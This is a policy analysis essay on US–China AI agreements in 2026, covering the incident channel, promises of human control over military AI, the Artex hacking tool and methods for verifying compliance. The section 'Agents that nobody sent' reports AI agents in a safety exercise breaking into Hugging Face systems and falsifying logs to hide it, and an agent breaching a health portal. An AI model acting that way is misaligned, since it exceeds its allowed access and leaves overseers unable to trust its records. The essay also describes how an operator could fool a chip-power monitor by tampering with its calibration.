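The 2024 promise doesn't cover the advice and warnings a leader would act on. If an AI system falsely reports an incoming attack and a president orders a launch in response, a human has still made the decision. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations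 against Iran. Neither government could have cited the 2024 promise over that report, even if the report had led to fighting.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent, who leads the administration's dealings with China, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. At the meeting, the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related security incidents. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The last row of the table compares statements about two different meetings.

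| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
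| Human control | No "major military operation" without a human involved (Bessent, on Shenzhen) | "AI must be kept under human control" (on the September summit) |

The two lists match almost word for word on the dialogue and the channel. If one government failed to set up its end of the channel, the other could cite that government's promise without having to prove that it had made one.

The two governments differ over what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China's foreign ministry responded politely but did not adopt the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement is trivial in itself, but American officials had announced an agreement that the Chinese statement did not confirm, which is a reason for some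 caution about Bessent's account of Shenzhen.

The two names could also cause a dispute over scope. The Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general, so the difference is probably harmless while relations are good. But the software that steers a small patrol boat is AI by most definitions, and few people would call it super intelligence. If the boat were in a collision, a government that didn't want to discuss it could say that it was not an "SI incident".

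### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent gave three versions of the promise within a few minutes. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

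These are different rules, as three imaginary cases make clear.

| | A human in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | A human involved in launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down a missile before anyone approves | Breach, unless switching the system on counts as involvement | Probably no breach | No breach |
| An officer launches a drone swarm that picks its own targets | Breach | Depends on the size of the attack | No breach, because an officer launched it |
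| Software orders a missile strike on an air base | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The word "involved" is also weaker than "control", which the 2024 promise used. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour is involved in every decision but, with 18 seconds for each one, may not be exercising much judgement.

Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day, according to *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times (Frudd, 2026). The newspaper asked the White House for more about the agreement but received no reply before publication. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They had also not yet decided which actions count as major.

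It is therefore unclear whether the two governments share any text on military AI. Bessent quoted no document. The Chinese wording from September is much more general. Keeping AI "under human control" could apply to a power station as well as a missile battery, and the wording doesn't identify any decision that a person must take.

If the United States accused China in 2027 of letting a drone swarm choose its own targets, Washington would cite the understanding as Bessent described it. Beijing could answer that it had promised only to keep AI under human control, and that an officer had launched the swarm and could have recalled it. The two governments would then disagree about both what Xi had agreed to and what the drones had done. India and China disagreed in the same two ways in June 2020 about the understanding their commanders had reached on 6 June. The law would be little help. The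 Vienna Convention applies only to written treaties, and although a spoken promise can bind a state in principle, the state relying on it has to show what the other side said and that it meant to be bound.

A commitment can still be cited in a later dispute even if nobody signed it. Obama and Xi signed nothing in 2015 when they agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, yet American officials cited the promise in 2018. Beijing denied the hacking but did not deny having made the promise. A public Chinese statement that a person must approve major military actions would support a later American complaint better than interviews with Bessent would.

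China would have the same trouble with a complaint against the United States. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit ended, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Creating the command would not violate any of Bessent's three versions, because it could still require a person to approve every strike. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the US military adopts AI, but Frudd reported that Congress had not passed them. If Congress did, China could cite a more exact American standard.

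### A channel without a definition of "incident"

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. The published terms leave out nearly everything an operator would need to know:

- **What an incident is.** Before the summit, Bessent had spoken of AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and of cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. The American fact sheet includes neither example and lists no types of incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that there were two kinds: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI.
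- **How serious it must be.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy. Chan's example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its network by accident.
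- **Who staffs it.** The fact sheet names no agency on either side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
- **What follows an alert.** The published terms don't require the recipient to reply, investigate or keep the message private. Sisson thought an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

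The staff of the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres get regular practice from routine treaty notices. An AI channel used only in emergencies would give its operators very little practice.

The threshold is especially important because each government will otherwise set its own. Suppose an AI system has caused an accident abroad, and a warning would prevent the other side from misreading it as an attack but would also reveal something about the system. If disclosure does the sender 2 units of harm and a misreading would do it 20, the sender gains by giving the warning whenever it puts the chance of a misreading above 2/20, or 10 per cent. A government that believes it is ahead has more to hide, so disclosure might do it 6 units of harm, and it would then stay silent until the chance reached 30 per cent. The government that is behind would receive fewer warnings than it gives,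 and might take this for bad faith.

Trump's remarks suggest that the United States has a lot to lose by sharing information about its AI. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said after the September summit, adding that the United States led by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent seemed more willing to share in November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He may have meant methods that reveal little about the models themselves, but it is hard to explain a test for a dangerous ability without revealing something about where that ability appears.

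The two governments had scheduled the next exchange in their dialogue for November. Trump and Xi discussed AI that month in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had guessed in September that their meeting would be the scheduled exchange. If a conversation between the presidents counts, the exchange took place on time. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session in November, where they could have started to fill in the missing terms.

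### Artex

The New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that US officials suspected hackers linked to China of using an AI tool, Artex, to break into several government systems. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations test their own defences. It is open-source, so anyone can download and change it, and hackers soon adapted it for attacks. AI agents do much of the work that a human intruder once did, typically by trying many known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed. The FBI warned in an alert on 13 November that intruders using Artex had in some cases gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours.

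The suspected targets included the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Agriculture Department and a CIA system for analysing public information. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* reports that the CIA system was unclassified and that an American official said the problem there was over. The damage may therefore have been modest, but investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

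The evidence that China hacked several US agencies is circumstantial but fairly good. Diario de Cuyo's *China habría hackeado varias agencias de Estados Unidos*, which carries the New York Times story in Spanish, reports that the Texas security firm SpyCloud examined a server the attackers had apparently rented and found data on their targets. SpyCloud concluded with high confidence that the victims included the Agriculture Department and the telecommunications company Charter. The attackers worked during Chinese office hours, and their choice of networks suggested that a state was behind the attack. American officials at first suspected China only tentatively but had become more convinced.

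The use of Artex adds only modestly to the case against China. Microsoft has reported that Chinese state-linked groups use the tool, but that others do too. Researchers can spot Artex fairly easily because of the way its author wrote it, but they still have to work out who is using it. By early November they had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed online. Suppose investigators initially put the chance that China was responsible at 50 per cent, and that Chinese groups use Artex in 60 per cent of their intrusions and other hackers in 30 per cent of theirs. Finding Artex would then raise that chance only to about 67 per cent.

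The accusation was also informal, made by officials speaking to a newspaper. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The FBI's alert had not blamed China for the government breaches. Even so, Liu Chang, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, responded that China cracks down on hacking and objected to the use of cybersecurity to "smear" it.

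Neither side cited the September agreement in the accounts published by The Straits Times and Gulf News. The embassy called for more dialogue and "new international rules" on cybersecurity, but its quoted statement did not mention the dialogue the two presidents had announced ten weeks earlier.

Despite this public silence, Washington may have used the channel to send Beijing a message about Artex before anyone spoke to the press. Governments set up such channels to talk privately, and the American warning to Russia in October 2016 became known because officials leaked it. But the channel may not have been working yet, since Bessent had said in November that the two governments were still establishing it.

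Even with a working channel, Washington could only have sent China a warning or a question about Artex. It could not have accused China of breaking a commitment, because none applied. The September agreement sets up ways to talk and forbids nothing. The 2015 promise on hacking covers only the theft of business secrets for commercial advantage, not ordinary espionage such as a break-in at the CIA. Artex also fits poorly with the dangers Bessent described before the summit, because a state that uses AI to spy has neither lost control of its agents nor been attacked by a non-state group.

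Trump had already weakened any such complaint. "We spy on China. They spy on us," he told Fox News before the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Hindustan Times' *'We spy on China, they spy on us'*. Asked whether he would tell Xi to stop, he said Xi would ask him to stop, and added, "I don't know if I would do that". He made the first remark about two weeks before the Artex accusation, when reporters were asking about a suspected Chinese spy who had been close to the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some reports of the Artex case quote it without its date, which makes it look like a reply to the accusation.

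Trump had said much the same in May. After a summit in Beijing, he told reporters that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had responded by talking about American attacks on China (The Daily Beast's *Trump Gives Bonkers Approval to Massive Foreign Spying Ops* (2026)). Trump agreed, saying, "What they do, we do too." The exchange resembles reciprocal reference, except that neither president had an agreement to cite. Each could only compare the other country's conduct with his own country's, which gave neither a reason to stop.

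An incident channel might be more useful when nobody knows who carried out an attack. In late November the College Board, which runs American university entrance tests, reported a break-in that looked like the work of Artex or something similar. On 30 November Canada said it had suspended some online services after an apparent attack by people using AI tools, whom it did not identify. If a server behind such an attack were in China, the United States could ask China to investigate without accusing its government. The 2013 US–Russia arrangement provided for such inquiries.

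### Agents that nobody sent

The channel is best suited to accidents. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and then falsified logs to try to conceal what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA describes both cases, and Triolo told the broadcaster that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

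If the health portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing might have traced the intrusion to an American company and suspected an intelligence operation. Washington could have promptly told them that the company's agent had acted on its own and how to shut it out. This message would be most believable if it arrived before Beijing had noticed anything, because a government that has ordered an intrusion has little reason to reveal it to the victim. Beijing would learn much less if Washington said this only after a Chinese complaint, because a guilty government would also call the intrusion an accident.

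An early warning requires the company's engineers to notice what the agent did, which takes longer if the agent has altered the records, and to tell their government. Officials then have to decide whether to tell a rival. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without such a rule, a government may learn about its own company's accident from the country that was harmed.

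Warnings about accidents also need not assign blame, unlike most of the complaints in the earlier cases. The closest parallel is the Russian telephone call that ended the mistaken American bombing of Syrian soldiers in September 2016. A Chinese message about a runaway American AI agent could work the same way if the company could still stop the agent.

### Is the arrangement worth having?

An article in War on the Rocks argues for treating the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures. The agreement doesn't slow either country's AI research or change which one is ahead, so both can accept it while they compete. An arms control treaty would be far harder to conclude. The nuclear treaty New START expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in replacing it. AI is harder to limit than missiles because the same systems have civilian and military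 uses, and neither government knows how large a military advantage it might be giving up. But both governments would lose from an accidental war. The article cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the Americans used to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

The experts who spoke publicly about the channel mostly had modest hopes for it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks. Such a conversation could still help somewhat with later complaints, because a government that has described a danger to its rival can't easily claim afterwards that it never thought of it.

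The rivalry could also undo the arrangement. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but Beijing suspended talks in protest in 2014 and 2022. Voluntary measures are also easy to drop, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Triolo thought the AI channel could stay useful through a period of tension, but only if each side protected the sensitive information it received.

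War on the Rocks also notes that the September arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement. This matters less for the incident channel than for the promises about human control. If Washington warns Beijing that an American agent has entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese engineers can check the warning by searching the network, but they have no similar way to check whether an American officer or a program approved a strike.

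## What evidence could support a complaint about an AI deployment

Suppose an armed drone sinks a patrol boat near a disputed reef. An officer ashore may have studied the video for a minute and ordered the shot, or software on the drone may have chosen the boat and fired. The boat's government would recover the same missile fragments and radar track either way. If the two governments had promised that people would approve such strikes, the boat's government would have a good complaint if the software had made the decision, but it couldn't tell whether it had.

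Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the detector that experts built to tell the two apart by the neutrons they emitted. An officer's approval emits nothing a detector could measure. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable test for spotting a dangerous system in advance.

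### Why a breach is hard to see

The same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending only on its control software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject inspection of that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, once the inspectors had left they could upload a version that attacks on its own. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, compared the change to throwing a switch. They also thought the most powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which a state would struggle to hide. A rival might therefore learn that such a weapon exists without learning whether it acted alone on a particular day.

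Secrecy makes this worse, especially for nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025) points out that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI in its nuclear command system. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) found the official positions of China, India and the United States so unclear that it had to rely heavily on technical journals, news and industry reports.

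Human approval can also be nominal. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to a national leader, who has no other information. People also tend to defer too much to computers, which psychologists call automation bias.

Finally, an accident can cause a breach or look like one. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then reported an attack. In 1983 a fault in the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system falsely indicated an American missile launch (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). A rival that saw forces go on alert after a false alarm like these might suspect that software had taken over. If a fault makes a drone fire, its government has broken a promise of human approval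 without deciding to.

### A game in which breaches can go unseen

The game in the first section assumed that each state sees every breach. Suppose instead that the evidence is imperfect. If a state cheats in a round, the other side notices with probability *q* and ends cooperation for good. If nobody cheats in a round, a false alarm still ends cooperation with probability *f*. The payoffs (3 each when both comply, 5 for cheating a partner who complies, 1 each after a breakdown) and the weight *w* on the next round stay the same.

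Cheating once gains a state 2 and raises the chance of a breakdown from *f* to *q*. A breakdown costs the state 2 in every later round in which cooperation would otherwise have survived. Measured from the next round, that loss is worth 2/(1 − *w*(1 − *f*)), so complying pays if

2*w*(*q* − *f*)/(1 − *w*(1 − *f*)) ≥ 2.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating once, and the right side is the gain. If *q* is 1 and *f* is 0, the formula gives the old result that *w* must be at least 0.5. The table uses a *w* of 0.9, which describes a patient state.

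| Chance of a false alarm (*f*) | Chance of catching a breach (*q*) | Expected loss from cheating | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.57 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 3.10 | Yes |

In the third row the other side is no better at catching cheats than in the second, but the agreement holds because there are fewer false alarms. When *f* is 0.2, an agreement between two honest states lasts only five rounds on average, so each has less to lose by cheating. The other side then has to catch about 51 per cent of breaches to deter cheating, compared with 21 per cent when *f* is 0.05.

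Governments partly choose these numbers. A government that ends cooperation at the first suspicion will catch more breaches but also punish more innocent partners. Better evidence can raise *q* without raising *f*.

### How often would an accusation be right?

Altmann suggests two signs that software may have made the decisions in an attack. A weapon may have reacted too fast for a person, or a swarm may have split into more independent groups than its owner could plausibly have operators for. A strike controlled by a person can also seem too fast if the operator was ready.

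Suppose a government believes that 10 per cent of a rival's strikes break the promise, and that a warning sign appears in 60 per cent of breaches and 20 per cent of innocent strikes. Out of 100 strikes, it would see the sign in 6 of the 10 breaches and 18 of the 90 innocent strikes. If it accused the rival every time it saw the sign, it would be right in 6 cases out of 24, or 25 per cent. If the sign appeared in only 2 per cent of innocent strikes, 77 per cent of the accusations would be right. If the sign instead appeared in every breach but still in 20 per cent of innocent strikes, the figure would rise only to 36 per cent.

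A 25 per cent chance may justify asking a private question, but it is a poor reason to end an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists steps for such ambiguous cases, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to partial penalties. Asking first also lowers *f*, provided an innocent state has convincing evidence with which to clear itself before cooperation ends.

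Several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it exposes | Training or deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed decision records | That a command came from an operator's console before the weapon fired | Almost nothing until someone opens a record, then video and tactics | Deployment |
| Inspection of command procedures | Who is supposed to decide, and with what information | Chains of command and reaction times | Deployment |
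| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training a model or running one | How heavily a data centre is working | Mainly training |
| Network taps and security features in chips | Which models and data a large data centre used | Models and code, unless special safeguards protect them | Both, at large scale |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret orders, hidden sites, faked records | Sources on one side, secrets on the other | Both |
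| Incident reports | What went wrong, and when the operator knew | Faults that an enemy could exploit | Mainly deployment |

### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can check in advance what a weapon's software will do, so they propose checking afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack. The procedure relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a recording. Changing even one bit of the recording produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the hash.

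1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to both sides, stores a hash of this recording with the time of the order to fire.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired.
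4. Inspectors collect the hashes at regular visits, while the state keeps the recordings.
5. If a strike looks suspicious, the inspectors ask for the recording and calculate its hash again.

If the two hashes match and the order came before the shot, the inspectors know that the recording is unaltered and that the console was in contact with the weapon. They can also see how long the operator looked at the target, which helps show whether the approval was only nominal. Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, but the glass boxes still need to be developed and tested.

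The seal protects a recording from later changes but doesn't show that the recording was true when the console made it. A state could stage the scene or feed the console a generated video. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. The scheme also doesn't cover unregistered weapons. A drone that destroys itself in the attack has to transmit its data first, and an enemy might jam the transmission.

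The evidence would also arrive late. Altmann would keep the recordings closed until they no longer matter to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. The delay weakens deterrence, as slow attribution does after a hack.

Even so, sealed records would make a refusal to answer more informative. Suppose the government whose suspicion had reached 25 per cent asks to see the recording, and that a guilty state would refuse 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 30 per cent of the time, to protect its secrets, a refusal would raise the suspicion to 50 per cent. If sealing and delaying the records reassured innocent states enough that they refused only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise it to 86 per cent.

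Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could define it as a procedural violation in itself. The injured side could then complain about the other side's visible failure to produce a record it had promised.

### Inspecting the procedures

Another approach is to examine the rules for how a military is supposed to make decisions, some of which are already public. According to Su and colleagues, India has announced that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A rival can cite such rules when it asks a question.

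Inspectors could learn more by watching an exercise. They could check whether the officer who approves a strike has any information that didn't come from the software, and whether the officer ever rejects a recommendation. An exercise could test whether commanders meet Gubrud and Altmann's standard of being able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment.

Militaries would have good reason to refuse such inspections. An enemy who knows how long an approval takes and which officers give it could attack before the approval comes through and target those officers first. Officers may also behave differently in front of inspectors than in battle. The two sides may not share a standard for the inspection, since governments disagree about what human control means. Russia has argued that even discussing "forms and degrees of human involvement" is inappropriate.

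### Watching chips and data centres

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which are largely independent ways to check the same rules. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A state that cheats will look for the weakest check, so each layer has to establish that the state used its declared data centres as it said and within the rules, that it made no undeclared use of them, and that it has no hidden ones.

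These layers are designed for thousands of advanced chips running for months, the scale needed to train a leading model or serve one to millions of people. The targeting software on a drone needs far less computing power, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Their technical layers could help enforce a limit on very large military models, but they would miss most of the software that chooses targets.

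Chip sensors have advanced quickly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip, recorded 23.4 hours of current, and taught a detector to recognise permitted work and flag anything else. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips in a data centre would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could look for patterns across many chips instead.

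Kimpson also showed how an operator could defeat the detector by secretly training a model while the inspectors recorded the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold hid one kind of secret training completely, so the detector raised no extra alarms.

Even a perfect version of this sensor would be little help in the case of the sunken patrol boat. It distinguishes training from inference, which is the running of a finished model, but a program that recommends a target and one that helps a student with homework are both doing inference.

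Other methods come closer to deployment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the chips were used, but they would still have to decide whether the use was allowed. Security features in the chips could eventually let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing it, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

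The law has also focused on training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the main rules based on computing power set their thresholds by the amount used to train a model and do not cover what happens when people run it. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology to support them, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. This matters here because the accused party in a bilateral dispute is a state.

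Most proposals for international agreements therefore still call for human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include checks built into the chips. The control system it adopts would gather chips into monitored facilities, which is hard to imagine for chips already inside missiles and drones.

### People who know

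Secrets are harder to keep when many people share them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting many of the people who built and ran the data centres. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is about 95 per cent if 300 people know and about 10 per cent if 10 people know.

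An order to let a drone squadron fire without approval could easily be known to only ten people. Governments can vet and watch a group that small, and a military is unlikely to welcome a programme that invites its officers to meet foreign inspectors. Automation may also shrink the number of people who know about larger projects, though Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, for example to run organisations and maintain buildings.

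Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the other side's permission. An intercepted order allowing autonomous fire would be better evidence than any sensor reading. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. A government with such evidence may not want to reveal its source, as with the election hacking of 2016, but it can still use the evidence to decide which sealed records to request, without explaining its choice.

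Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. The three are stronger together than any one of them alone, because a state that stages its recordings needs more people to keep the secret. But the combination requires routine inspections, which the United States and China have not agreed to for military AI.

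### Duties to report

A duty to report incidents would require the party that knows most to come forward first. Baker and colleagues suggest using it to establish who is responsible when a company breaks an international rule. A cloud provider or its government should normally notice a violation on its own computers before a foreign inspector does. Suspicion falls on the customer if they report the violation, and a provider or government that stays silent may be complicit.

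The second inference is weak when the operator may not have noticed what happened. A company whose agents had falsified logs, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, could stay silent in good faith. Reports also reveal faults that an enemy could use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, includes incident reporting among its policy options, but mainly between a country's own government, laboratories and AI companies. Companies would find domestic reporting easier than reporting to a rival.

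A company could also use Gubrud and Altmann's seal for its incident reports. If it stored a hash of each report with a neutral body on the day it wrote the report, it could later prove what it had known and when, although a false report would also get a valid seal.

### Three promises tested

The understanding that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting requires human involvement in major military operations. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The published terms of the September 2026 AI channel don't require either side to warn the other about an agent that has escaped control, but that would be a natural promise to add.

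| | People approve strikes | No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Notice of runaway agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the injured side can see | The strike | Nothing before a launch | Damage in its own networks |
| What it has to prove | That nobody really made the decision | How a secret command system works | That the other government knew and kept quiet |
| Best evidence | Sealed records | Published procedures, exercises, intelligence | Its own logs and dated incident reports |
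| Likely innocent explanation | A quick operator, or a fault | A false warning | The company had not noticed, or had not told its government |
| Temptation to break it | High when speed decides a fight | Low | Moderate, since a warning reveals weaknesses |

A complaint that a state launched a strike without human approval would be weak without records, since the strike's speed alone proves little. With honest records, inspectors could detect breaches from a small sample. If 10 per cent of a state's strikes broke its promise of human approval and inspectors opened 30 recordings at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. The agreement would also have to define approval and exempt defences against incoming missiles, which often can't wait for a person. Gubrud and Altmann would allow such defences under human supervision.

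**No AI in nuclear launch decisions.** The injured side would have no series of strikes to sample, and a complaint after a launch would come too late. Lin considers limits on AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable", because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without reading its code, and a state could easily disguise the code's purpose. An accusation is also less likely to be right, because neither government seems to want software to make the launch decision. If the chance of a breach is 1 per cent before any evidence, the warning sign in the earlier example raises it only to about 3 per cent.

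A dispute would more likely be about the systems that warn and advise the leader, which the 2024 statement left out. American policy in 2022 was wider, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. China said in a November 2025 white paper that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Each government could cite the other's policy in a complaint, but neither policy describes the systems it covers precisely enough for an outsider to find a breach.

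**Notice of runaway agents.** The injured side could most easily find evidence that this promise had been broken, because much of it would be on its own computers. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would find it hardest to show that Washington knew and failed to warn it. If each government had to pass on a company's report within, say, three days, the two sides could compare the date of the report with the date of the warning. Without such a rule, Washington could always say that it had only just found out. A government that passed off its own spying as an accident would also have to explain why it had sent no warning.

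### Must verification come first?

Altmann gives the classic argument for putting verification first. A party that secretly keeps a banned weapon could defeat a more honest one, and fear of this could lead even honest governments to cheat, so each needs a reliable way to check the others. Baker and colleagues similarly expect states to hesitate to limit their own AI if they can't trust their rivals to do the same. Some experts quoted by Su and colleagues go further, saying that promises of human control over nuclear weapons offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a supporting framework. Lin instead concludes that governments should not rely on agreements they can't verify, and should manage the risks of their own systems through self-restraint.

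On the opposing side, Gubrud and Altmann point out that states have kept some promises without formal verification, such as the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect, and on weapons designed to blind. These are imperfect precedents for AI, because a surgeon can often see the damage from a banned bullet or laser but can't tell from it whether a person or a program chose the target.

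Others see unverified steps as a way to start. The participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that governments could simply copy the nuclear inspection system, and its report recommends building norms and confidence gradually. Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for AI arms control and that confidence-building measures are a more realistic step. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating such measures is useful in itself because it opens channels between governments that they can use later.

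The same division appears in reactions to the 2024 nuclear statement. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* called it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but would not call that an agreement. War on the Rocks published a similar view, describing the statement as a "valuable first step" with much work still to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment, ideally binding, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI systems from escalating towards nuclear use.

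How good the evidence must be depends largely on how tempting it is to cheat. With a *q* of 0.3 and an *f* of 0.2, the expected loss from cheating in the game was 0.64, enough to prevent a breach worth 0.5 but not one worth 2. A government gains little or nothing by handing a nuclear launch to software, so a promise not to do it can hold even when the evidence is very poor. Letting drones fire without approval could decide a battle between equal forces, because the side that waits for communication and human judgement may lose its target. A government would take a serious risk by relying on an unverified promise not to do that.

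Altmann observes that governments have sometimes used verification as an excuse, claiming that an agreement was unverifiable to avoid opposing arms control openly. States can start collecting evidence without waiting for a treaty. He suggests that they could try sealed records as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming on request that a recording is authentic. A government that expects a rival to accuse it falsely could start alone, since it would need proof that its officers had made the decision.
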